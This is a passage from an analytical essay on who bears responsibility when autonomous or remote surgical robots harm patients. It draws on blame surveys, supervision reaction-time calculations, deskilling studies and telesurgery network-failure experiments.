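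One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. French investigators described a combination of causes, including the feedback the aircraft gave the crew and the crew's training and responses. American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. Before the crash, Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

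Elish argues that the rules left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed, though she doesn't claim that they made no mistakes. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. This autopilot had disconnected as designed, so it hadn't malfunctioned. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

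If a surgical robot's instructions require the surgeon to watch at all times and stop the robot when necessary, she could be blamed for a torn artery whether or not she had time to prevent it. In telesurgery, the local surgeon may be the one exposed to blame. If the connection fails while an instrument is gripping a vessel, he has to deal with a problem that began with someone else's equipment, and the patient's family will remember that he was in the room.

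Operators don't always take the blame. In the Therac-25 case, the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing about the malfunction unless patients reported pain. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly right after highly publicised accidents. If a hospital investigates a surgical injury for months, the surgeon might therefore avoid blame, as the Therac-25 technicians did.

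Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and mostly American news coverage, so it can't show how common the pattern is. The label is also easy to misuse. It doesn't fit a surgeon who ignores a clear warning with plenty of time to act, because that surgeon is at fault.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

One reply to the gap argument is that people can accept responsibility when they choose to use the machine. Sparrow reports that armed forces prefer this approach for their existing autonomous weapons. It seems to suit surgery, where the hospital decides to buy the robot, the surgeon decides to delegate a step, and the patient can agree beforehand.

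Sparrow objects that holding a surgeon responsible because she accepted responsibility in advance may be unfair if she can't control what the machine does. Whether he is right depends on what she accepted. A surgeon can promise to explain any injury to the patient and do her best to repair it, and a hospital can promise to pay compensation. Those promises bind them even if nobody did anything wrong, so accepting responsibility in advance can provide accountability and compensation. But it can't make a careful surgeon blameworthy, even if she signs a form that says any mistake is her fault.

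Accepting responsibility for a robot's mistakes requires a real choice about using it. A surgeon who knows how often the robot makes mistakes, and who is free to do the step by hand, accepts meaningful responsibility when she starts the robot. A junior surgeon accepts much less if her hospital has already scheduled the operation around it. Asking her to sign for the robot's mistakes would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a system she had little control over.

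Rudzicz and Saqur hold designers and developers responsible for the behaviour of current systems, which mostly carry out specific tasks that clinicians start and control. They deliberately leave open who would be responsible if a more autonomous surgical robot performed badly.

### Holding organisations accountable

Sparrow looks for an individual to blame. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Responsibility for the torn artery could be assigned in a similar way. The hospital chose the robot and trained its staff, and the developer decided that the policy was ready to sell. Both can explain their decisions, pay compensation and change their practices, even if the engineer who selected the training data has since left.

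In telesurgery, the remote surgeon may work for one hospital and the local surgeon for another, while separate companies run the network and make the robot. Unlike soldiers in an army, they have no common commander. Unless they agree beforehand who is responsible for what, the problem of many hands remains.

A hospital can also apologise and pay compensation when none of its staff did anything blameworthy. That meets the patient's need for an answer, but it doesn't show that anyone was to blame, so organisations do more to make a responsibility gap tolerable than to close it.

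### Is a robot like a trainee?

Surgeons already delegate to people whose movements they can't fully predict. A senior surgeon might let a trainee clear the fat from an artery while she watches. If that leaves no responsibility gap, perhaps delegating the same step to a robot's control policy doesn't either.

The comparison between delegating to a trainee and delegating to a robot applies to the senior surgeon's own duties. In both cases, she has to choose a suitable task, know roughly what the trainee or robot can do, and pay attention. If she fails at any of these, she is at fault.

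Opacity is not the important difference either. Matthias observes that we also can't look inside other people's heads, which is why we use examinations and demonstrations to find out what they know. Testing a neural network is much the same, and in one respect easier, because a developer can put identical copies of a policy through the same difficult case a thousand times.

Suppose a senior surgeon delegates sensibly and watches closely, but the trainee tears an artery because he is hurrying. The trainee is to blame. He can tell the family what he thought he was doing and apologise, and they can question his account if it sounds self-serving. Next time, he can refuse to start a step he isn't ready for. If a robot's control policy makes the same movement, the senior surgeon's responsibility stays the same, but nobody bears the trainee's share. Even a system like SRT-H, which outputs its next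 step in words, could not apologise to the family or be forgiven by them.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make enough decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but don't understand enough to bear full moral responsibility. He expects autonomous weapons to remain in this position for the foreseeable future. The comparison doesn't fit a surgical policy exactly, because the policy has no purposes of its own. But it too can affect the outcome without being able to answer for it, which is why comparing it to a trainee fails.

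If anyone can take on the trainee's missing share of responsibility, it is probably the developer. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers of an autonomous machine to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Developers of a surgical policy have more control than such parents because they choose the demonstrations it learns from, decide when to release it, and can withdraw it after the first injury.

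### Whom people blame

Whom the public blames is relevant to moral crumple zones, though it is a separate question from who deserves the blame. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) reports the iRobotSurgeon survey, which collected 2,191 complete responses from 78 countries in 2020. Respondents read five short cases in which a patient was harmed and chose the party they considered most responsible.

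| Case | What the robot did | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| A patient bleeds during remote heart surgery, and a local surgeon steps in. | Followed the remote surgeon's movements | Remote surgeon, 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope gives the wrong location for a blood vessel, and the vessel is damaged. | Informed the surgeon | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
| A spinal screw goes into the wrong place, although the surgeon programmed the robot correctly. | Carried out the surgeon's plan | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
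| A hip replacement goes as planned but leaves the patient in more pain. | Planned and performed the operation | Surgeon, 45.6% |
| A robot can't manage a complication during pancreatic surgery. | Made all the main decisions | Manufacturer, 36.7%; surgeon, 33.4%; hospital, 23.3% |

As the robots took over more decisions, respondents agreed less about whom to blame. Jamjoom and colleagues also see support for Elish's concept, because a third of respondents blamed the surgeon in the pancreatic case, where the robot made the decisions. But the surgeon had referred the patient for the procedure, and some respondents may have blamed the referral, which weakens this evidence. In the hip case, the surgeon had recommended an operation that went to plan but left the patient worse off, so respondents had an obvious reason to blame the recommendation.

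The cases also do not isolate the effect of autonomy. Respondents blamed the manufacturer more for the telescope, which made no surgical decisions, than for either of the most autonomous robots. They seem to have cared at least as much about whether the equipment had malfunctioned as about how autonomous it was.

In the telesurgery case, most respondents didn't blame the local surgeon, who was nearest the patient. The survey's totals imply that about 8% blamed the manufacturer, which leaves about a quarter for the local surgeon, the hospital and everyone else combined. But the network worked normally in this case, so the result is weak evidence of whom people would blame after a lost connection.

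Respondents could choose only one party, so the even split in the pancreatic case might mean that they disagreed, or that many of them would have divided the blame if they could. Very few saw a responsibility gap. Of the 10,955 answers, 308 (under 3%) came with a comment that nobody was responsible, but the question encouraged people to name someone. The sample also overrepresented men, medically trained people and highly educated people, and 27 of the countries contributed one response each.

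*Robotic surgery* (Brar, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports partly similar results from a smaller British survey. Of the 216 people surveyed in 2021, 61.8% blamed the manufacturer for a freak malfunction outside the doctor's control. Medical professionals were more likely than others to do so, whereas healthcare workers in the international iRobotSurgeon survey blamed manufacturers less and surgeons slightly more. The questions may explain this difference, because the British question ruled out the doctor's control, while the iRobotSurgeon totals included cases in which the surgeon made every decision. Nearly two-thirds of the British respondents were under 25, so they don't represent patients well either.

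Experiments outside surgery have produced mixed results. Jamjoom and colleagues cite work by Awad and colleagues on cars driven jointly by a human and a machine, in which people blamed the human more when both made an error. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes two studies with conflicting results on crashes of equal severity. In one, participants held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver, while in the other they judged the crash more harshly when automation had caused it.

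A robot's behaviour also affects how people assign responsibility. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kim and Hinds found that people gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit even when its autonomous behaviour hadn't directly contributed to the task. They also found that people blamed the humans involved less when an autonomous robot was more transparent about its decisions. If that holds in operating rooms, a display explaining the robot's choices could shift blame away from the surgeon without reducing her control.

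## Whether a supervising surgeon can still step in

It is fair to blame a supervisor for a robot's mistake only if she could have prevented it. In what Yip and Das call supervised autonomy, the surgeon adjusts the software's plan before the robot starts, then makes sure the robot carries out the task safely. The participants in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* all expected the surgeon to be in the room even if the robot did the operating, and they expected her to intervene if necessary. They also raised the possibility that she would rely on the robot too much.

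Chappell and Teven (2023) write in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?* that surgeons must understand their role during the automated parts of an operation and how to intervene. But even a surgeon who knows how to stop the robot may notice a problem too late.

### From the error to the rescue

Suppose again that a learned policy is clearing fat from an artery and starts to pull at a bad angle. To prevent a tear, the surgeon has to notice the movement, understand what is wrong with it, decide to intervene, regain control of the instruments and act. She could respond faster if she were operating by hand, because she would already know what she meant to do, whereas as a supervisor she has to work out what the robot is doing from the way it moves.

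Whether a supervising surgeon notices a problem depends on where she is looking. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* estimates that a person takes 100 to 400 milliseconds to perceive an image after it reaches the eye. If a doctor's gaze rests on a growth in the bowel for less than 100 milliseconds, she may not recognise it. A surgeon could miss an instrument tip at the edge of the picture in the same way. Automation can also change how people move their eyes. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when software pointed out growths for them.

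A surgeon who has only been watching has a harder time understanding the state of the operation. A surgeon who has spent 20 minutes dissecting an area has felt, or at least seen, how the tissue responds to her movements. If the robot did the dissection, she may have to work out where the artery runs while it is already under tension. Surgical evidence on this point is scarce, but in aviation, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had control of the plane and still stalled it. That crash shows that having the controls isn't enough to prevent an accident, though a single case can't show how often surgeons would lose track of an operation.

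Deciding whether to step in becomes harder when the robot has a good record. If it has cleared 200 arteries without trouble, the surgeon may assume an odd movement is a clever one. Stopping the robot can also be risky, for instance when a clip is half closed.

**Regaining control** takes longer if the surgeon has to get to the console from the patient's side. The software also has to release its authority to command the instruments. **Acting** may be as simple as letting go of the tissue, or it may mean clamping a bleeding artery by hand, a skill she may not have practised lately.

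Researchers have published little on how long surgeons take to notice a robot's error and take over from it. Colan and colleagues summarise 19 studies in which a robot assisted a surgeon at a console. The results they list include completion times, workload scores and how often instruments left the camera's view, but no times for either step.

### Eight millimetres from a vessel

If an instrument under software control is moving at 10 millimetres per second towards a vessel 8 millimetres away, the supervising surgeon has 0.8 seconds to stop it before it reaches the vessel.

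Stopping the robot takes 1.5 seconds if the surgeon needs 0.3 seconds to see the movement, 0.7 to understand it and decide, and 0.3 to press a stop pedal, and the robot needs another 0.2 to come to rest. Of these assumed figures, only the first has any support from the eye-movement research. If the instrument keeps its full speed throughout, it travels 15 millimetres and ends up 7 millimetres beyond the point where it first touched the vessel. Steady braking over the final 0.2 seconds would shorten both distances by about one millimetre.

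For the override to work, the instrument must move no faster than the available distance divided by the total time. To stop 2 millimetres short of the vessel, it has 6 millimetres available, so the limit is 6 ÷ 1.5, or 4 millimetres per second. The limit changes a lot with the assumed time:

| Assumed total time | Distance travelled at 10 mm/s | Fastest speed that leaves a 2 mm margin |
|---|---|---|
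| 0.8 s: watching closely, foot on the pedal | 8 mm, just touching the vessel | 7.5 mm/s |
| 1.5 s: the example above | 15 mm | 4 mm/s |
| 3 s: looking at another screen when the error begins | 30 mm | 2 mm/s |

Even these limits are generous, because they assume that the movement looks wrong from the start. Suppose the robot was meant to approach the vessel and stop 3 millimetres away. The first 5 millimetres would look normal. By the time the surgeon could see an error, the instrument would be 0.3 seconds from the vessel, and she needs that long just to see the movement. If seeing the error and stopping the robot takes 1.5 seconds in total, the robot would have to move at less than 2 millimetres per second to avoid touching the vessel, even with no safety margin.

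Moving that slowly everywhere would make operations very long. A robot could slow down only near vessels, but its software would then have to locate them correctly, and a mistake in locating them may be what caused the error. A stop pedal is therefore a reasonable safeguard against slow mistakes but a poor one against fast mistakes near fragile tissue.

The kidney robot described earlier avoided much of this time pressure by waiting for a person to approve each cutting path. The supervisor could take as long as necessary but had to be able to recognise a bad plan.

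### Checking the machine's answer

People tend to follow a machine's advice even when they have good reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) tested a kind of check that surgical teams may have to make just before drilling into bone: whether navigation software has correctly lined up X-ray images taken during the operation with a three-dimensional scan. If the alignment is a few millimetres off, the drill can go into the wrong place.

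Five people with engineering backgrounds, chosen to resemble the company representatives who might do this job, accepted or rejected alignments of the pelvis. They made 12 judgements without help, 12 with an AI's verdict, and 12 with the verdict and an explanation. The explanation included a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI and an indication of whether the AI was certain. An alignment counted as good if its average error was below 2 millimetres.

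| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 54.7% |
| People with the AI's verdict | About 71% |
| People with the verdict and explanation | 68.1% |
| AI alone | 76% |

The AI helped people when it was right, but they often failed to overrule it when it was wrong. Participants trusted the AI more when it came with an explanation, but were slightly less accurate overall. With only five participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

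Overall accuracy is also a misleading measure. Cho and colleagues weighted the scores to match their full test set, in which about 72% of the alignments were bad. Someone who rejected every alignment without looking would have scored about 72%, a little better than the people who had the AI's help. The most serious mistake is accepting a bad alignment. The AI did this in 18.8% of all cases, and a human check is useful mainly if it catches those.

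None of the five participants was a surgeon, and no patient was involved. Cho, Wu and colleagues warn in *Feeling the Stakes* that desk-based experiments like this often lack the realism of surgery. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or noise and time pressure might make them check less well.

One possible remedy is to monitor the supervisor's attention. Cho, Taylor and Unberath, in *Misjudging the Machine*, recorded people's gaze during the same sort of task. They found that people whose eyes paused on more points made smaller errors of judgement (p = 0.016), though this doesn't show that making someone look at more points would improve her judgement. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*, designed a robot for placing screws in the spine that is meant to act with some autonomy only while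 the surgeon is fully concentrating, as judged from her gaze. This would detect a surgeon who has turned to another screen, but it might miss one who is looking at the right place while thinking about something else.

### Losing the skill to take over

A surgeon who has delegated the same step for two years may no longer do it well herself. The best-known evidence for this worry comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths. The centres used the software only on some days, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

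The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, 795 before doctors began using the software and 648 afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed.

This observational study can't show that the AI caused the drop. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software over the same months. The patients differed between the two periods, although the researchers adjusted for some of those differences. Detection rates fell the most at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The study also had no data on how long the doctors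 spent inspecting the bowel.

The workload also changed. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this increase might explain the result. His suggestion is more plausible because, in the study's second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% of examinations in the first period. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but one would expect it if something besides the AI had changed.

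Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors might have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected help from a computer. The cause may make little difference to a patient whose surgeon has to take over, but it matters for the remedy, because practice restores a lost skill, while inattention requires a change in how the surgeon works with the machine.

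Pedersen and colleagues found no such decline in Norway. The 13 doctors in their trial performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after the researchers took it away. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after losing it. For the inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctors had done the examinations. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

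The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped and the Polish ones were still using it on other days. If so, the Polish results are more relevant to a supervising surgeon, who will usually have to take over from a robot she is still using. Learning with AI may also help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better quality measures in later endoscopic examinations by doctors who had trained with it, but the study was retrospective and covered only six people.

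Spotting a growth on a screen is also a very different skill from clamping an artery, and the evidence from surgery itself is mostly opinion. Röttger, Schulze-Kissing and Manzey surveyed 213 German surgeons from 94 hospitals about navigation aids, which show where an instrument is inside the body. The surgeons reported high trust in the aids and saw loss of skill as a possible risk mainly for inexperienced colleagues. In Congdon (2026), *AI in the OR*, the spine surgeon Ehsan Jazini says a major concern for training programmes is how to keep teaching basic skills amid so much technology.

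A colleague can partly make up for a skill the surgeon lacks. Chappell and Teven recommend that a surgeon who is comfortable with the AI-assisted method but not with open surgery should have a colleague available who can convert to an open operation. This works only if someone in the hospital still does enough open operations to be good at them.

### Attention that automation frees

Surgeons make many mistakes even when they control the instruments themselves. Chappell and Teven cite an observational study in which cognitive errors in carrying out care were the most common human failing behind adverse surgical events. A tired surgeon who has to operate, clear blood and move the camera may miss something she would have seen with less to do.

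*A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* tested this idea with a robot that suctioned blood while the surgeon controlled the main instruments. The robot estimated the surgeon's mental workload from her brain signals and eye movements, with about 80% accuracy, and could start suction when she was under strain. In one experiment, users finished faster and found the task less mentally demanding when the robot handled suction than when they did it themselves. *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload* (2026) reports a similar benefit from software that frames the camera's view during keyhole surgery.

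Experienced surgeons may benefit less from an automated camera than trainees do. In *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery*, ten urologists and trainees built a replacement bladder from tissue outside the body, with and without the automated camera. They averaged 33 minutes with it and 34 without. The less experienced residents and fellows each saved nearly two minutes on average, while the most senior surgeons took almost three minutes longer. This is weak evidence, because the ten participants were split into three groups, but surgeons with years of habits may well find it harder to work with a camera that moves by itself.

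These experiments support handing over secondary tasks more strongly than handing over the dissection itself. A surgeon with a suction assistant is still cutting, so she has to watch the tissue and keep track of where she is. If the robot does the cutting, the freed attention makes the patient safer only if she uses it to watch the robot.

How much supervision is worthwhile also depends on the task. *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) found that a robot performed best with minimal supervision on a simple horizontal incision. On more complex tasks, closer human involvement improved performance but took longer. Supervising every delegated step equally closely would waste a surgeon's attention.

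### Testing whether supervision prevents harm

Supervision improves safety if a supervised robot injures fewer patients than the same robot would by itself. Deciding whether surgeons should delegate at all requires comparing the supervised robot with a surgeon operating by hand. Lower workload and greater trust don't answer either question.

Testing on patients whether supervision prevents injuries would be impractical. Suppose an unsupervised robot would tear an artery in one operation out of 300, and supervision would halve that rate. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), researchers would need about 14,000 operations in each group to detect the difference. No ethics committee would let the robot operate unsupervised on half of the patients.

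Researchers could instead plant errors in operations on model organs or dead tissue. They could randomly assign surgeons to watch the robot with a stop pedal, to approve each movement in advance, or to operate by hand. Letting the robot run unsupervised would provide a baseline. The planted errors would have to be rare and unannounced, because someone who expects a mistake every few minutes will watch much more closely than a surgeon on her fortieth uneventful operation. The researchers would measure the time from the first visible sign of an error until the instrument stops, and count injuries prevented, injuries missed and unnecessary stops. Repeating the test after months of routine use would show whether the surgeons had become slower or less skilled, if a similar group had kept operating by hand for comparison.

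A cheaper test, based on the kidney experiment, would be to run the plans a supervisor rejects on spare gel kidneys and count how many cut into the tumour.

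## How the connection fails and what delay does to an operation

Unlike a surgeon in the same room as the robot, a remote surgeon sees a mistake slightly after it happens, and her correction takes more time to reach the patient. In today's telesurgery she chooses every movement herself, but how much control she had over an injury can depend on how well the network was working at the time.

### Delay, jitter, packet loss and link loss

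The network can delay both the surgeon's commands to the robot and the video she sees. Suppose the tip of an instrument is moving at 10 millimetres per second, and the total delay between her hand moving and the movement appearing on her screen is 300 milliseconds. If she stops her hand the instant the tip appears to reach a vessel, the tip stops 3 millimetres past that point. The distance is the same whether the delay is in the commands or the video, because video delay lets the tip travel on before she sees it arrive, and command delay lets it travel on after she stops. To her, the instrument seems to lag behind her hand and then overshoot.

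Surgeons compensate for delay by slowing down. Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery*, mention a natural strategy called "move and wait", in which the operator makes a short movement and waits to see the result before making another. They tested a simpler aid, motion scaling, which makes the instrument move less than the operator's hand. At a ratio of three to one, a 3-millimetre overshoot shrinks to 1 millimetre. Ten people with no experience of telesurgery tried this with a computer mouse, at delays of 250 to 750 milliseconds. Scaling movements down to 40% or less reduced their errors at every delay tested, but the best setting differed from person to person.

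Jitter is variation in the delay. A surgeon can get used to a picture that is always 100 milliseconds old. But if the delay is 50 milliseconds now and 150 a second later, the same hand movement seems to produce a different result each time. Engineers can smooth out jitter by holding early packets until the late ones arrive, but this makes the delay longer.

An average latency can hide jitter. In the randomised trial by Wang and colleagues, the network between Beijing and Hangzhou had a mean round-trip time of 30.6 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 5.7, while the standard deviation on the other three routes was below 0.1. Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues compared two connections in a rehearsal without patients in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (2026). The private 5G connection had a latency of 32.4 milliseconds and jitter of 30.8,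 compared with 12.0 and 6.8 for the wired connection. They used the wired connection for their patients because it was more predictable.

Packet loss means some packets never arrive. A robot that receives about a thousand commands a second can miss a few without the surgeon noticing. Compressed video is more fragile because a few missing packets can spoil a whole frame, and the surgeon then sees smears, blocks or a picture that jumps. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026) cites an earlier test over 2,000 kilometres in which losses of 3% to 7% corrupted the image and distracted the operators.

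In a link loss, commands, video or both stop completely. If only the commands stop, the surgeon sees the instruments stay still while her hands move. If only the video stops, the picture freezes but the instruments may still follow her hands. Losing only the video is more dangerous because a frozen picture can look like live video of a patient lying still, and if she moves her hand to check, she also moves an instrument she can't see. When both stop, she sees the same frozen picture and can't tell whether the robot is still responding to her commands. On a console without force feedback, the handles feel the same in all three cases.

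This distinction also matters after an injury. The robot's records could show that it received every command on time and carried it out correctly, even though the surgeon controlling the instruments was watching video two seconds old and so lacked the knowledge she needed to guide them.

The surgeon also needs to hear the team beside the patient. During a remote hysterectomy described in *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology*, the sound was sometimes so poor that the team limited conversation to essential surgical instructions. That was reasonable, but such a limit discourages passing remarks, such as "that looks a bit dark", that might warn the surgeon of a problem.

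Many of these failures have ordinary causes, such as network congestion, equipment faults and damaged cables. *Toward safe clinical deployment of remote robotic surgery in Japan* (Hara, Morihiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of congestion at a shared 5G base station. Just 200 megabits per second of traffic from other users caused packet loss and degraded the video. When the network gave the surgical data priority, the connection stayed stable with more than 1,000 megabits per second of competing traffic. Deliberate interference can also interrupt a connection, and wireless links are more exposed to it than optical fibre.

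### Moving pegs over a bad connection

At the University of Virginia, Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of delay, packet loss and repeated outages on the same task. Fifteen graduate engineering students sat at a surgical console and did an exercise that surgeons use in training, moving six pegs across a simulated board and passing each peg from one instrument to the other in mid-air. Each student did it 12 times, for a total of 180 trials and 1,080 peg transfers.

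A program between the console and the simulated robot delayed or discarded the commands, following statistical models of real mobile networks. It did not change the video. Each kind of fault had three levels of severity, and the students encountered them in random order.

| Fault in the commands | Average time per peg | Pegs transferred successfully | Recoverable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 s | 99.6% | 14 |
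| 10% of packets lost | 24.4 s | 93.2% | 28 |
| 30% of packets lost | 26.6 s | 97.8% | 27 |
| 50% of packets lost | 36.2 s | 95.5% | 34 |
| 100 ms delay | 27.1 s | 95.6% | 20 |
| 300 ms delay | 34.1 s | 92.2% | 47 |
| 500 ms delay | 47.9 s | 92.2% | 75 |
| Outages, 10% loss | 28.9 s | 100% | 17 |
| Outages, 30% loss | 47.4 s | 95.5% | 67 |
| Outages, 50% loss | 64.3 s | 97.7% | 37 |

The errors are totals for 15 trials, and the first row shows the average of three sets of trials without faults. Errors include collisions, dropped pegs that the student could pick up again, and repeated attempts at the same movement.

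The pattern of the losses mattered more than the number of commands lost. With half the packets lost, a transfer took 36 seconds when the losses came in short bursts and 64 seconds when they came in outages of up to two seconds. Of the three outage conditions, frequent outages of up to one second caused the most errors. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the students couldn't predict these outages well enough to plan their movements. During a longer outage, a student may have just waited.

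The students also moved their hands further when commands were lost. Each command in this system specified how far the hand had just moved, so if one was lost, the instrument fell behind the hand and stayed behind. To reposition their hands, the students pressed a clutch pedal that temporarily disconnected them from the instruments. They pressed it about nine times per trial on a good connection and 25 times with the worst outages. Delay had little effect on clutch use because every command still arrived.

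During outages, the students made small movements to find out whether the connection had returned. This does no harm with a plastic peg, but if a surgeon did it with a needle through a blood vessel, the connection might return mid-movement and the needle could damage the vessel.

When transfers took longer, students tended to rate the task as more frustrating and more mentally and physically demanding, though the correlations were modest (0.36 to 0.38). Students who made more errors also rated their own performance lower.

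The results can't set a safe limit for patients. None of the students was a surgeon, and the pegs were rigid and didn't bleed. The success rates are also noisy. The lightest packet loss produced more failures than the heaviest, and three of its six failures came from one student. Because the video was always intact, the students could see at once that an instrument had stopped. A remote surgeon whose video fails along with her commands would know less than they did.

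### Why latency limits disagree

Published limits for latency range from 50 milliseconds to more than 300. Like the latency figures for individual operations, they often cover different parts of the delay. *Telemedicine and 5G Technologies* describes the usual measurement, a ping, which times only the round trip over the network. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* reports an extreme case, a test on surgical models 300 kilometres away in which commands took 18 milliseconds and video took 350.

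The limits also mark different effects. One may be the shortest delay that a surgeon notices, and another the delay at which she can no longer finish the task. Hara and colleagues report that Japan's 2022 guidelines for remote surgery limit end-to-end delay to 100 milliseconds, which leaves a margin below the delays at which most surgeons struggle. In their own tests of the hinotori, a Japanese surgical robot, surgeons completed their tasks with delays of up to 180 milliseconds, though their fine movements became less accurate beyond 120 milliseconds. The companies that make the robot and run the mobile network took part in those tests.

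The boldest claim for a higher limit on delay comes from a Chicago study, *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care* (Bartlett, Bianco and colleagues, 2026). Optical fibre connected two American universities 681 miles apart, and surgeons at each operated on cadavers at the other. The researchers added up to 300 milliseconds of delay to imitate a satellite link. The robot contributed another 50 milliseconds and the network 28, for a maximum of 378. The surgeons performed 12 gallbladder removals and 14 dissections of the right side of the large bowel.

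A senior surgeon scored the work between 4 and 5 out of 5 in every category, and the scores didn't fall as latency rose. The gallbladder operations didn't take longer with more delay either. The bowel dissections became faster at longer delays (p = 0.005), which is hard to explain as a benefit of delay. The surgeons may have become quicker with practice, especially if they faced the longer delays later in the study. *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, the journal version of the study by Merchant, Bianco and colleagues, reports that only four surgeons took part. The habits of one or two could therefore also have affected the result.

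A cadaver doesn't bleed, and Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that their operating times leave out the time needed to control bleeding. A surgeon dissecting still tissue can make up for a delay by moving slowly. But if she has just cut an artery, she needs to find and grip it before blood covers the view, and the patient loses more blood the longer she takes.

One cadaver had a bile duct injury. The researchers attribute it to poorly preserved tissue and say there was no error in the dissection. They may be right, but one injury in 12 gallbladder removals is too few to show whether delay contributed. Several of the researchers worked for Sovato, which provided the connection, or Virtual Incision, which makes the robot.

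Anvari found, in work cited by Lim and colleagues, that surgeons adapted to delays of up to 150 milliseconds with little conscious effort but had to slow down deliberately at about 175 to 200. In a study on animals, surgeons reported much more difficulty above 270 milliseconds, and the researchers put the practical limit at 320. Bartlett therefore went too far in telling the University of Illinois Chicago that the often-quoted limit of 150 milliseconds was "just conjecture" and that nobody had done real experiments. The criticism is fairer if it means that 150 milliseconds does not sharply separate safe from unsafe surgery.

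Remote suturing gets more obviously worse at longer delays. In the experiments reported in *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, tissue first tore at a delay of 600 milliseconds, in two of 15 stitches made without software assistance. At 900 milliseconds, it tore in seven of 15.

| Latency | What it marks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | Shortest delay at which some studies found impairment | Lim and colleagues |
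| 100 ms | Japanese guideline limit, end to end | Hara and colleagues |
| 120 ms | Fine accuracy began to fall in tests of one robot | Hara and colleagues |
| 175–200 ms | Surgeons had to slow down deliberately | Lim and colleagues |
| 320 ms | Practical upper limit proposed after animal operations | Lim and colleagues |
| 378 ms | Longest delay tested on cadavers in the Chicago study | Bartlett and colleagues |
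| 600 ms | Tissue began to tear during remote suturing | *Enhancing telesurgical safety* |

Surgeons have already operated on patients at latencies above the Japanese limit. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports an average latency of 164 milliseconds for four operations between Asia and the Middle East, with no effect on any step. A hospital can defend allowing such an operation, but only for the procedure and surgeon it considered. A single limit for the whole operation does not account for differences between tasks, since a delay that is harmless while the surgeon frees a gallbladder from the liver may be too long for stitching an artery.

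### Cutting one of two lines

A surgeon can adapt to a steady delay, but skill can't help her if her commands stop reaching the robot. Hospitals can reduce that risk by sending the data over two lines at once. *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions* (Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this in northern Japan, with the console in Hirosaki and the robot 100 kilometres away in Towada. One line had a guaranteed capacity of 10 megabits per second, and the other was a cheaper commercial line with no guarantee.

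Equipment at each end sent a full copy of the commands or video down both lines, and the receiver used whichever copy of a packet arrived first. If one line failed, the other was already carrying all the data. The two lines differed in delay by a few milliseconds, so the researchers added a buffer to cover the moment when the faster one failed.

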